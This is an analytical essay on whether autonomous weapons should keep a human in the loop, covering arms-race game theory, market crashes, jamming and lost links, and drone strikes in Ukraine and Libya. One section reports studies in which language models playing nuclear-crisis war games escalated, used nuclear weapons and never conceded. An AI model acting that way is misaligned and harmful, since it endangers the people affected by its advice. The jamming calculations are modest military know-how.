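The game changes if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose an army gains only 1 point from being faster, still loses 3 from being slower, and loses 2 from its own mistakes. Each army then does best by copying the other. If the enemy keeps a person in the loop, an army scores 0 by doing the same and −1 by removing its own. If the enemy has removed the person, an army scores −4 by keeping one and −3 by removing one. Both would keep the person if they could trust each other to do the same. With these numbers, an army should remove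 the person once it thinks the chance that the enemy has done so is above 50%. Rumours are therefore dangerous, because whether a person is in the loop may depend on a software setting that no outsider can see.

This last version is probably closest to Work's question of how to respond to an enemy who had already changed. But the numbers vary by task within the same army. For a system that protects a tank from rockets, *s* is enormous, because a crew that waits for approval may die. For an attack on a building that planners have studied for a week, *s* is close to zero. An enemy's decision to automate one of these tasks is therefore a weak reason to automate the other.

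### How far a fault can spread

The cost of mistakes depends partly on how long they continue:

harm before a stop = rate of attacks × share that are wrong × time needed to stop

Suppose a force makes 4 attacks a minute, 5% of them are wrong, and its commanders take 10 minutes to notice a problem and stop the attacks. It makes 2 wrong attacks before they stop. If the force no longer asks for human approval, suppose it makes 12 attacks a minute, and its commanders take 20 minutes to notice and stop because nobody is looking at each target. At the same error rate, it makes 12 wrong attacks. To do no more harm than before, the machines would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

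They might manage that in familiar conditions. But if something unfamiliar raises the error rate to 50%, the slower force makes 20 wrong attacks before it stops and the faster one makes 120. A person who checks every target might also catch the fault at the first wrong target, although the Patriot crews show this is far from certain.

Identical software makes such a jump more likely to affect the whole force at once. Suppose 100 drones each attack one target, with a 1% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more wrong attacks is less than one in ten million. If they all run the same software and it misreads a new type of civilian truck, all 100 may be wrong together. The average could still be one wrong attack per 100, but it would come from a 1% chance that all 100 attacks are wrong.

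Human errors vary more than machine errors, because people differ in experience, attention and what they can see, but they are not independent. The Patriot crews had learned the same habits from the same training, and most of the Vincennes crew came to share one false belief.

Using a second copy of an AI model to check the first would do little to catch a fault that both share. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise answer that is still wrong. The paper, by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is about war games, but the point applies equally to weapons. An army could instead buy software from several makers, but it would have to test and maintain all of it, and the makers might have trained their systems on similar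 data.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets have already let automated systems act against each other at high speed, and regulators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. A trader was trying to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule allowed a feedback loop, because if fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the algorithm sold more, even without new buyers.

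FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 in all and bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

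The algorithm followed its instructions throughout, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem. Two armies would find such problems even harder to detect, since neither can test its software against the enemy's real software before a war.

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares, was simpler. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updated the software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete.

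On 1 August 2012, customers' orders switched on the old function on the eighth server, and the function could not detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares, or almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too.

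Knight therefore had people on the loop, and for a while they made the fault worse. Most of the time needed to stop the system went on working out what was wrong. Knight would have saved a great deal of money by disconnecting the system first and looking for the cause afterwards. At the average rate of loss, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. The Commission criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

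### Why war has no referee

Scharre compares the person in the loop to a circuit breaker, such as the five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash. The pause worked even though nobody had time to understand the crash. Every order passes through the exchange, so it can stop all traders at once, and none of them can gain by continuing.

No such body oversees two armies at war. An army that pauses by itself leaves its enemy free to keep attacking, which recreates the dilemma in the table. Armies also cannot undo a missile strike the way exchanges can cancel some completed trades.

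Each army can still limit its own weapons. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked if the firm had connected it to the router. An army could similarly make a swarm stop after a set number of attacks until a person restarts it, but an enemy who learned that number could use cheap decoys to trigger the stop. Rivals could also agree on rules for avoiding incidents. CNAS (2024) proposes such measures for American and Chinese uncrewed systems, drawing on a war game in which both countries sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea.

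War is also slower than a stock market, which makes a runaway exchange less likely. A trading program can send millions of orders, but a battery of 64 interceptor drones can make at most 64 attacks before someone reloads it. Ships take hours or days to move, and a drone may take 20 minutes to reach its target. These delays give people a chance to notice a problem and stop it, if they can still call the weapons back.

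Cyberattacks and jamming have fewer of these limits, so the market cases are a better guide to them than to tanks or ships. Limits on ammunition cap only the direct damage. A single mistaken attack on a warship could lead a government to start a war, even if people made every decision after that.

### War games with automated forces

No two highly automated armies have fought a major war, so researchers have used wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes one in which human players acted out a future crisis and all sides had autonomous systems. China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it.

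The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it became "a different game" once the fighting killed people. The designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anybody caring.

To show resolve, the players also changed how autonomous their weapons were, so speed is not the only reason to remove the human. Giving up control can be a threat, because the enemy then knows that nobody will be able to hold back at the last moment. If both sides do this, neither has a way to stop. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

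This is useful evidence about how people might behave with such weapons, but it comes from one exploratory game. The weapons were imaginary, so the game could not measure how often real ones would escalate by mistake.

More recent games replace the human players with language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

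The best-known games of this kind are in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that the simulation would replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

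At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one aimed at an enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. The rule biased the results toward escalation because its accidents could only escalate, while real faults can also make a weapon fail to fire. Still, once both sides have escalated close to all-out war, there is little room for an accident of any kind, and this would apply to human leaders too.

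GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one. The deadline was also a final turn that settled who lost, so the result does not show what happens when a model has less time to think.

### What the games show about real weapons

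The 95% figure is less surprising given how many choices each game involved. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 76 separate escalation scenarios instead of long games. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, mostly threats. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If a model had an independent 8% chance of picking a nuclear option at each choice, the chance of at least one in 31 choices would be about 92%. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a small tendency to escalate can matter a great deal.

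The source of the tendency is less clear. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training texts, which contain a lot about threats and resolve and much less about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the design of the games. In their game, the models avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and then the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they cannot separate the possible causes.

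Small changes in wording can also swing the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93%. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the models gave the same answer in all five identical runs for only 43% of escalation prompts. Percentages like these describe a model in a particular set-up and are a poor guide to how often it would start a nuclear war in other settings.

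None of these studies tests the software that would steer a drone or aim a naval gun. An image detector, for example, does not reason about whether backing down looks weak. The games are more relevant to headquarters, where models may advise commanders. Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help to shape what human strategists discuss. Work made a similar point in 2019, when Breaking Defense reported him saying that the real danger was a computer that analyses intelligence and tells people when to fire, especially nuclear missiles. In that case a person would be in the loop, but with all the weaknesses of human supervisors.

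To learn how automated forces interact, researchers would need to run both sides' control software together many times, with realistic sensors and faults. Armies could do this with their own software and a guess at the enemy's, but the guess would be the least reliable part of the simulation.

### When automation might calm a crisis

Automation could also make war less likely. A government that fears a surprise attack may strike first, or keep its forces ready to fire at a doubtful warning. If its defences can reliably shoot down incoming missiles without needing orders, it has less to fear from waiting. RAND researchers quoted by Gizmodo argue that AI could reduce distrust between nuclear powers if those powers find a stable way to live with it, though the researchers also warn about hacking and premature use.

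The Soviet Union's Perimeter system followed similar logic. By most accounts, it allowed officers in a protected bunker to launch a retaliatory strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the country's leaders had failed. The leaders could therefore risk waiting after an uncertain warning like the one Petrov received. But the system also created a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake, so its benefit depended on the sensors and the officers in the bunker.

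A strong automatic defence may also make its owner bolder, and a rival may suspect that it is meant to stop the few missiles that would survive a first strike. The calming effect is most plausible for defences that protect a ship, a base or a town and cannot do much else.

Another useful distinction is between shooting down a weapon and attacking whoever launched it. Suppose each automatic attack provokes an average of *r* automatic attacks in return. If *r* is below 1, one mistaken attack leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including the original. That is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until the weapons run out or somebody stops it.

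Machines that may only destroy incoming weapons keep *r* close to zero, because a drone shot down in flight gives the other side's machines little to retaliate against. A person then usually has minutes or longer to decide whether to attack the launch site. This lets a state respond to a faster enemy where speed matters most, while people still control escalation. However, some launchers will move away during that time.

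### Pledges on nuclear weapons

States' strongest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised, in one way or another, to keep people in charge of any decision to use these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. According to Stanford HAI, members of both parties in the United States also proposed a law to deny federal money to any AI that launches nuclear weapons, or selects targets for them, without meaningful human control.

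The game between two armies helps to explain why these pledges were possible. Leaders make very few nuclear decisions and would usually have at least a few minutes for each, so a machine's speed gains them little. A mistake could destroy their country. For most nuclear states, *c* is therefore far greater than *s*, and keeping the human is the better choice even if a rival removes its own. A state that expects an attack to kill its leaders within minutes may decide differently, and that expectation made Perimeter attractive.

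Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its pledge. The pledges also allow AI to supply the warning, the assessment of the enemy and the list of options. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that tools which replace human critical thinking and intuition at this stage would be destabilising even if they only give advice. A president with ten minutes and one recommended option is formally in control, but how much that control matters depends on who prepared the recommendation and whether anyone in the room has independent evidence to check it against.

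## When the link to the operator is lost

Scharre's other reason for taking the human out of the loop is lost communications. A person can approve an attack only if the weapon can send a picture or other data and receive an answer. An uncrewed weapon that can no longer do this has a *lost link*. Distance or a hill can break the link, and an enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequency.

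### Why the link fails near the target

A drone's receiver picks up the operator's commands and the jammer's noise together, and it can't make out the commands if the noise is too strong. Engineers measure this with the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, through similar antennas and in the same band, everything except distance cancels out:

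jamming-to-signal ratio = (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

If a jammer and an operator transmit at equal power, a drone 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer receives 100 times as much noise as signal. At 250 metres from the jammer, it receives 1,600 times as much. At that distance, a jammer with 1/1,600 of the operator's power could match the operator's signal. A portable device can therefore protect a single vehicle.

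Kateryna Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jammers in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Portable ones cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger ones, with powerful generators, disrupt much wider areas.

The link is therefore strongest just after take-off and weakest as the drone reaches its target, but the operator gets the clearest view in the last few seconds. The officer who steered an AGM-130 away from a Serbian church did so three seconds before impact. A jammer beside the church might have blocked that command.

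Terrain makes the same part of the flight difficult. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, quadcopters that an operator wearing video goggles flies into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer in a Ukrainian FPV team. The operator was often as much as 10 kilometres away, and when the drone came close to the ground, obstacles blocked the radio signal even without jamming. Some operators would make the drone climb first, then point it at the target and hope inertia carried it there.

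The operator may lose control of the drone before losing its video. The video travels in the opposite direction from the commands, to a receiver beside the operator. A jammer next to the target is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so if the jammer and the drone transmit at equal power, the noise at the receiver is only about as strong as the video signal. An operator could then watch a drone dive towards the wrong target and be unable to stop it.

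### What a weapon can do without its operator

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when its link fails. They have five main options.

| After losing the link, the weapon | Who chooses what it attacks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its crew | Nobody, since it doesn't attack | The jammer has protected the target, and the enemy may follow the drone home |
| Waits for the link to come back | A person, if it does come back | The target may leave, or the weapon may run out of power |
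| Destroys itself or crashes | Nobody | The army loses the weapon, and the wreckage may hurt someone |
| Continues to a target that a person approved | A person, before the link failed | Nobody can call off the attack if the scene changes |
| Searches for a new target | Software | Nobody checks the target |

Of the five options when the link is lost, only searching for a new target takes the choice of target away from people. A lost link is therefore a reason to remove the human only if the other four are unacceptable.

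According to Jajcay, the FPV drones that Ukrainian forces flew had no compass, satellite navigation or other navigational aid, and could not really hover or linger. If a cheap drone like this loses its link, it can't find its way home or wait for the link to return, so its owner has to choose between losing it and adding software.

That software can be simple. VGI-9, a targeting system that Bondar describes, has a cruise control that holds a drone's height, speed and direction when jamming cuts the link. Once the drone leaves the jammed zone, the pilot looks for a target and locks the system onto it, and the software steers the dive. This last step is called *terminal guidance*, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person has chosen what it will hit.

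Continuing to an approved target can be hard to distinguish from choosing a new one. Tracking software follows a pattern in the camera's picture, so if smoke hides a truck and a bus then comes out of it, the software may lock onto the bus. Designers might also let the software search for a similar object after it loses the first, but the operator's approval would not cover that new target. Breaking off the attack would be stricter, but a cheap drone that does this in a dive usually crashes nearby.

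Bondar reports that the range at which software can recognise a target in Ukraine has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72. The longer range lets the pilot hand control to the software before the drone reaches the jammer, but it also gives a car more time to pull up beside the target. The pilot also has to decide from a worse picture, since the same camera shows an object at 2 kilometres with about 1/44 of the pixels it would have at 300 metres.

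### How often drones hit

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones can then hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. These numbers are roughly consistent, because a hit takes nearly seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

How much the software helps depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. Bondar also reports that highly skilled operators typically succeed 30–50% of the time by hand. Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range in 2024 for manually controlled drones in general, and predicted 80% for new ones with AI. The software may therefore only double a good pilot's hit rate.

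Jajcay counted the outcomes of his own team's drone sorties in 2024 and 2025. In 43% of sorties, the drone hit the intended target and its charge exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jamming accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3%. If the drones lost to enemy jamming had instead hit as often as the rest, the success rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%.

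That is a large gain, but far smaller than the fourfold or fivefold gain Bondar's figures imply. Some of the difference probably comes from better aim and from drones that would have lost their signal near the ground. Some may come from how people count, because Bondar says Ukrainian forces accept an impact within a "reasonable radius" of a target, a looser standard than Jajcay's. Jajcay's figures are limited too, because they cover one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and its commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly on.

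Figures for 2026 are similar, though they come with little detail about how they were measured. A terminal guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50, reportedly makes strikes up to four times as likely to succeed. The Bumblebee, an AI quadcopter from the American company Swift Beat, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70% of the time. These drones are no longer rare, and in July Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reported that autonomous attack drones were hitting Russian supply lines hard.

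The best evidence for autonomy under jamming therefore supports terminal guidance, in which a person still chooses the target. If a drone can lock on from 1 kilometre and the jammer covers only 300 metres, the pilot can approve the target before the link fails. Letting software choose the target helps only when the link fails before anyone can see the target, as may happen under wide-area jamming or on a flight of several hundred kilometres.

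The target also doesn't always escape when a drone attack fails. Jajcay says that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit. He doesn't recall any strike on a target beyond the range of mortars. Mortar shells cost less than $100 each, compared with about $500 for a drone sortie, and jamming doesn't affect them. Where mortars are available, an army can often accept losing a drone when its link fails, but it may have no second weapon to send against a target deep behind enemy lines.

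### Ways to keep the link

An army can also spend money on the link itself. The surest method is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it. Nobody can jam the cable, and it carries a clear picture all the way to the ground, so the operator can still turn the drone away at the last moment. The drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle, because it doesn't need power for a radio transmitter.

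The cable also restricts how the drone can fly. It can snag on an obstacle, and it may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. Several operators Jajcay knew resisted using fibre-optic drones for this reason.

Cost has become a bigger problem. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one in 2025. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has since risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. For the price of one long spool, an army could buy seven radio-controlled drones or 50 of The Fourth Law's guidance modules. A commander who is short of money will be tempted to use the module, even though, unlike the cable, it doesn't keep a person in control until impact.

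Drones controlled by fibre-optic cable are still common. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* puts them at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, but the Kyiv Independent reports the opposite pattern, with Ukraine relying on cable far less than Russia does.

A relay brings the transmitter closer to the attack drone. Suppose a second drone hovers 2 kilometres behind the attack drone and repeats the operator's commands, and the jammer is 1 kilometre in front of the attack drone. By the formula, the attack drone now receives four times as much noise as signal, instead of 100 times. The relay is also jammed. It is 8 kilometres from the operator and 3 from the jammer, so it receives about seven times as much noise as signal. Neither link is good enough yet, but the radios have much less noise to overcome.

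In this example, a frequency-hopping radio can overcome the rest of the jammer's advantage. It switches rapidly between channels in an order that the enemy doesn't know. If it uses 100 channels, a jammer that can't follow the hops has to spread its power over all of them, which leaves 1/100 for each. Hopping alone would make the signal as strong as the noise at 1 kilometre, where the jammer originally had a 100-to-1 advantage, but at 250 metres the noise would still be 16 times as strong. With the relay as well, the signal would be stronger than the noise even at 250 metres.

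The calculation ignores hills, and a real jammer may be much more powerful than the operator's transmitter. Relays also need a second aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down. But Bondar's account of the American company Skydio suggests that much of the vulnerability was a design choice. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies because it was built to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemy jamming was hardly a concern. It performed badly in Ukraine because of Russian jamming. After more than 30 visits there, Skydio built a successor that can resist jamming. Jajcay found that frequency hopping was still rare on cheap FPV drones in 2025.

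Long-range drones can relay data for each other through a mesh network. Russia has put cameras and mesh networks into the drones it sends against Kyiv, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). This can keep a person in the loop far from the front, but it doesn't protect civilians if that person wants to hit them.

Ukraine also has Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The military analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that it is almost impossible to jam. Russian forces used it too until they were effectively cut off. An army that relies on such a link to keep humans in control of its weapons may lose that control if someone outside the army decides to cut off its access.

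Finally, jamming creates problems for the side that does it. Jajcay notes that the enemy's own drones couldn't fly while its jammers were on. A jammer also gives away its position by transmitting. Researchers at the Centre for Information Resilience counted nearly 80 Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems that Ukraine targeted in March and April 2026. Lost links are therefore often temporary, which strengthens the case for weapons that can wait for the link to return.

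### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case of a weapon that may have chosen human targets without a link to its operator is also the least certain. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya the year before, as they retreated from Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It said that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

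That describes what the Kargu-2 could supposedly do. The panel did not describe a particular attack in which the drone chose its own target, or say that anyone died in one. It also wrote that the weapons had engaged Haftar's forces "remotely", which could mean operators were flying them. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

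Nobody has established what people set before launch or what, if anything, the software selected. The evidence that the drone was in Libya is much stronger than the evidence that it was used autonomously.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut, 2024

The Ukrainian test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut has a clearer source, since the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it himself at a 2026 press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He called the drones' setting "Terminator" mode. According to OII's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), people launched the drones and set them to attack a given area, and the software chose every target within it.

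According to Kokhanovskyy's account in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. He says people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing that his technology works, and Small Wars Journal adds "if true" to its summary. But admitting to a test of something Ukraine's rules forbid would not obviously help him sell it, and the modest result makes his account more believable. No independent investigator appears to have confirmed it.

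The piloted drones sent afterwards could find bodies and a wrecked truck. They couldn't show whether the soldiers had been fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when they were attacked, or why the other drones in the attack had no reported hits. Since the piloted drones could reach the area and send back pictures, an operator might have been able to choose targets there, which makes the need for the test questionable. Jamming may have been heavier during the attack, but the published accounts don't report this.

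### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

According to them, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Near the station, software chose the exact point of attack, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed the tanks.

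Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are far too small to run the most capable general AI models. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the software had been trained to attack.

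This evidence is much stronger than that from Libya or Bakhmut. The missing antenna makes it very unlikely that a person was steering, and the stored code, if the officials read it correctly, shows what the software was searching for. The minicomputer alone would prove little, because the same product also steers drones to targets that people have picked. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from their photographs. But as Meduza points out, neither was the drone that killed the three people, and the account of that drone's code comes from one side in the war. Bondar told the Times that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

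People had chosen the petrol station, although "guided entirely by AI" is a fair description of the flight. Software that picks a tank within a site chosen by a person is closer to terminal guidance than to the Bakhmut drones, which had a whole area to search. A pilot with a perfect link might have aimed at the same tanks and hit them, perhaps killing more people, but could also have seen a young woman running and turned the drone away. Nobody could turn this drone away, because its designers had given it no way to receive a command.

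The makers or users of the drone, and of the ten near Bakhmut, had therefore decided beforehand to do without a link, rather than losing one. That may have been a response to jamming, but an army could want such drones even without it. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, and its launch crew is harder to find, which matters because pilots have become prime targets.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine was also testing AI systems that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

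### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russian jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv throughout the day. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, reports that Ukraine's Air Force counted 35, most of them apparently Geran-5s and almost all aimed at the capital. The drones killed ten people (nine by the mayor's count), injured 59, and damaged nearly 40 residential buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy.

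Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blames lost links for much of the chaotic pattern of Russian drone attacks on Kyiv. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), he says that one jamming system over the city blocked satellite navigation and another blocked radio control. The drones then used their own guidance systems and attacked "anywhere". On his account, the drones' software chose which buildings to hit after people had chosen the city.

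Beskrestnov also said that when these drones lose remote guidance, they normally search for a target until they run out of fuel. He thought Russia had used a different procedure that day, but NV doesn't explain what it was.

The equipment for such attacks exists. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also says the drones used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on widely available parts, such as a single-board computer costing about $100. But autonomous navigation is different from autonomous target selection. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Such a drone can fly to a building that a planner chose, even without satellite signals or a radio link.

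Beskrestnov inferred random targeting from where the drones hit, but other explanations fit the same pattern. Some of the damage came from falling debris, which killed two people in one district. Officials have also accused Russia of deliberately aiming at the city centre. In *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Skuratov (2026) cites analysts and officials who warn that a jammed drone with AI guidance may attack any building in the city. Skuratov also reports that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, accuses Russia of openly targeting embassies. Rob Lee sees a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks, since before September Russia rarely struck the government and diplomatic quarter by day.

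Each explanation may be true of some of the drones, since some could have kept a link through a mesh network while others lost theirs. To find out, investigators would need to recover the computers and radios, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Until they publish such findings, the Kyiv case is stronger evidence of what Ukrainian officials believe than of what the software did. Either way, Russian commanders are responsible for sending the drones at a crowded city.

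If Beskrestnov is right, the effect of jamming depends on what a drone is programmed to do when it loses its link. If it crashes or turns back, jamming protects the target. But Beskrestnov says that jamming can neither bring down the drones he describes nor steer them to a chosen area. If they search for something else to hit, jamming may save a power station but lead a drone to destroy a block of flats. An attacker could even use this risk to discourage the defenders from jamming at all.

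### No recall and no second look

Autonomy keeps a weapon useful under jamming, which can save the lives of soldiers who depend on it. The risk depends on how long the weapon flies without a link and what it can find in that time. A drone that locks onto a tank 1 kilometre away cannot be recalled for about half a minute. One that searches a city until its fuel runs out can attack long after the situation that justified the launch has changed. Nobody can call off the attack, even though the drone's own side may have moved troops into the area or the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire.

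Losing the link also makes it hard to find out what happened, though a second drone can help. *Ukranian Drones*, an account from the front in 2025, describes a Ukrainian pilot who chose a building and handed control of a Bumblebee to its software. The Bumblebee lost its signal as it dived, but it continued and hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact. Footage of the outside of a building can confirm that the drone hit the right one but not who was inside, and it was unclear whether the attack had harmed any Russian soldiers.

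An army can't measure how often its software is wrong if it can't check its attacks. Suppose all ten drones near Bakhmut had hit legitimate targets. A weapon that is wrong 26% of the time would still make no mistakes in ten attacks about once in 20 tries, so this result would not rule out an error rate that high. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the army would have to inspect about 300 attacks, made in conditions like those of the next battle, and find no mistakes.

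Kryzhanivska relays the analyst Ivan Luzghin's argument that Russia is using its daytime attacks on Kyiv as live tests and judging the results partly from footage that civilians post online. This is Luzghin's interpretation, but it would explain why Russia flew these drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down. Such footage shows what burned, so it would help an engineer who wants to know whether the drone hit a building, but a commander would learn very little from it about whether the building was a proper target.

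Software carries less risk when people know what is in the area. *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports Ukraine's statement that the drones that struck Russian military aircraft in 2025 used AI to find and hit their targets when they lost their signal. Planners can study an airbase for weeks beforehand. Parked bombers have a distinctive shape, few civilians are likely to be near them, and satellite pictures can later show which ones burned. Nobody could call the drones back once the signal was lost, but a mistake would most likely have meant hitting the wrong aircraft or empty tarmac.

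## Arguments from law, responsibility and dignity

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if a drone never mistook a civilian for a soldier, with or without a link to its operator. These objections concern who is responsible for a killing, or whether a machine should ever choose a person to kill. Critics often combine them with objections that such a drone would remove, so it can be hard to tell what evidence would change their minds.

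### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law has three main rules about attacks.

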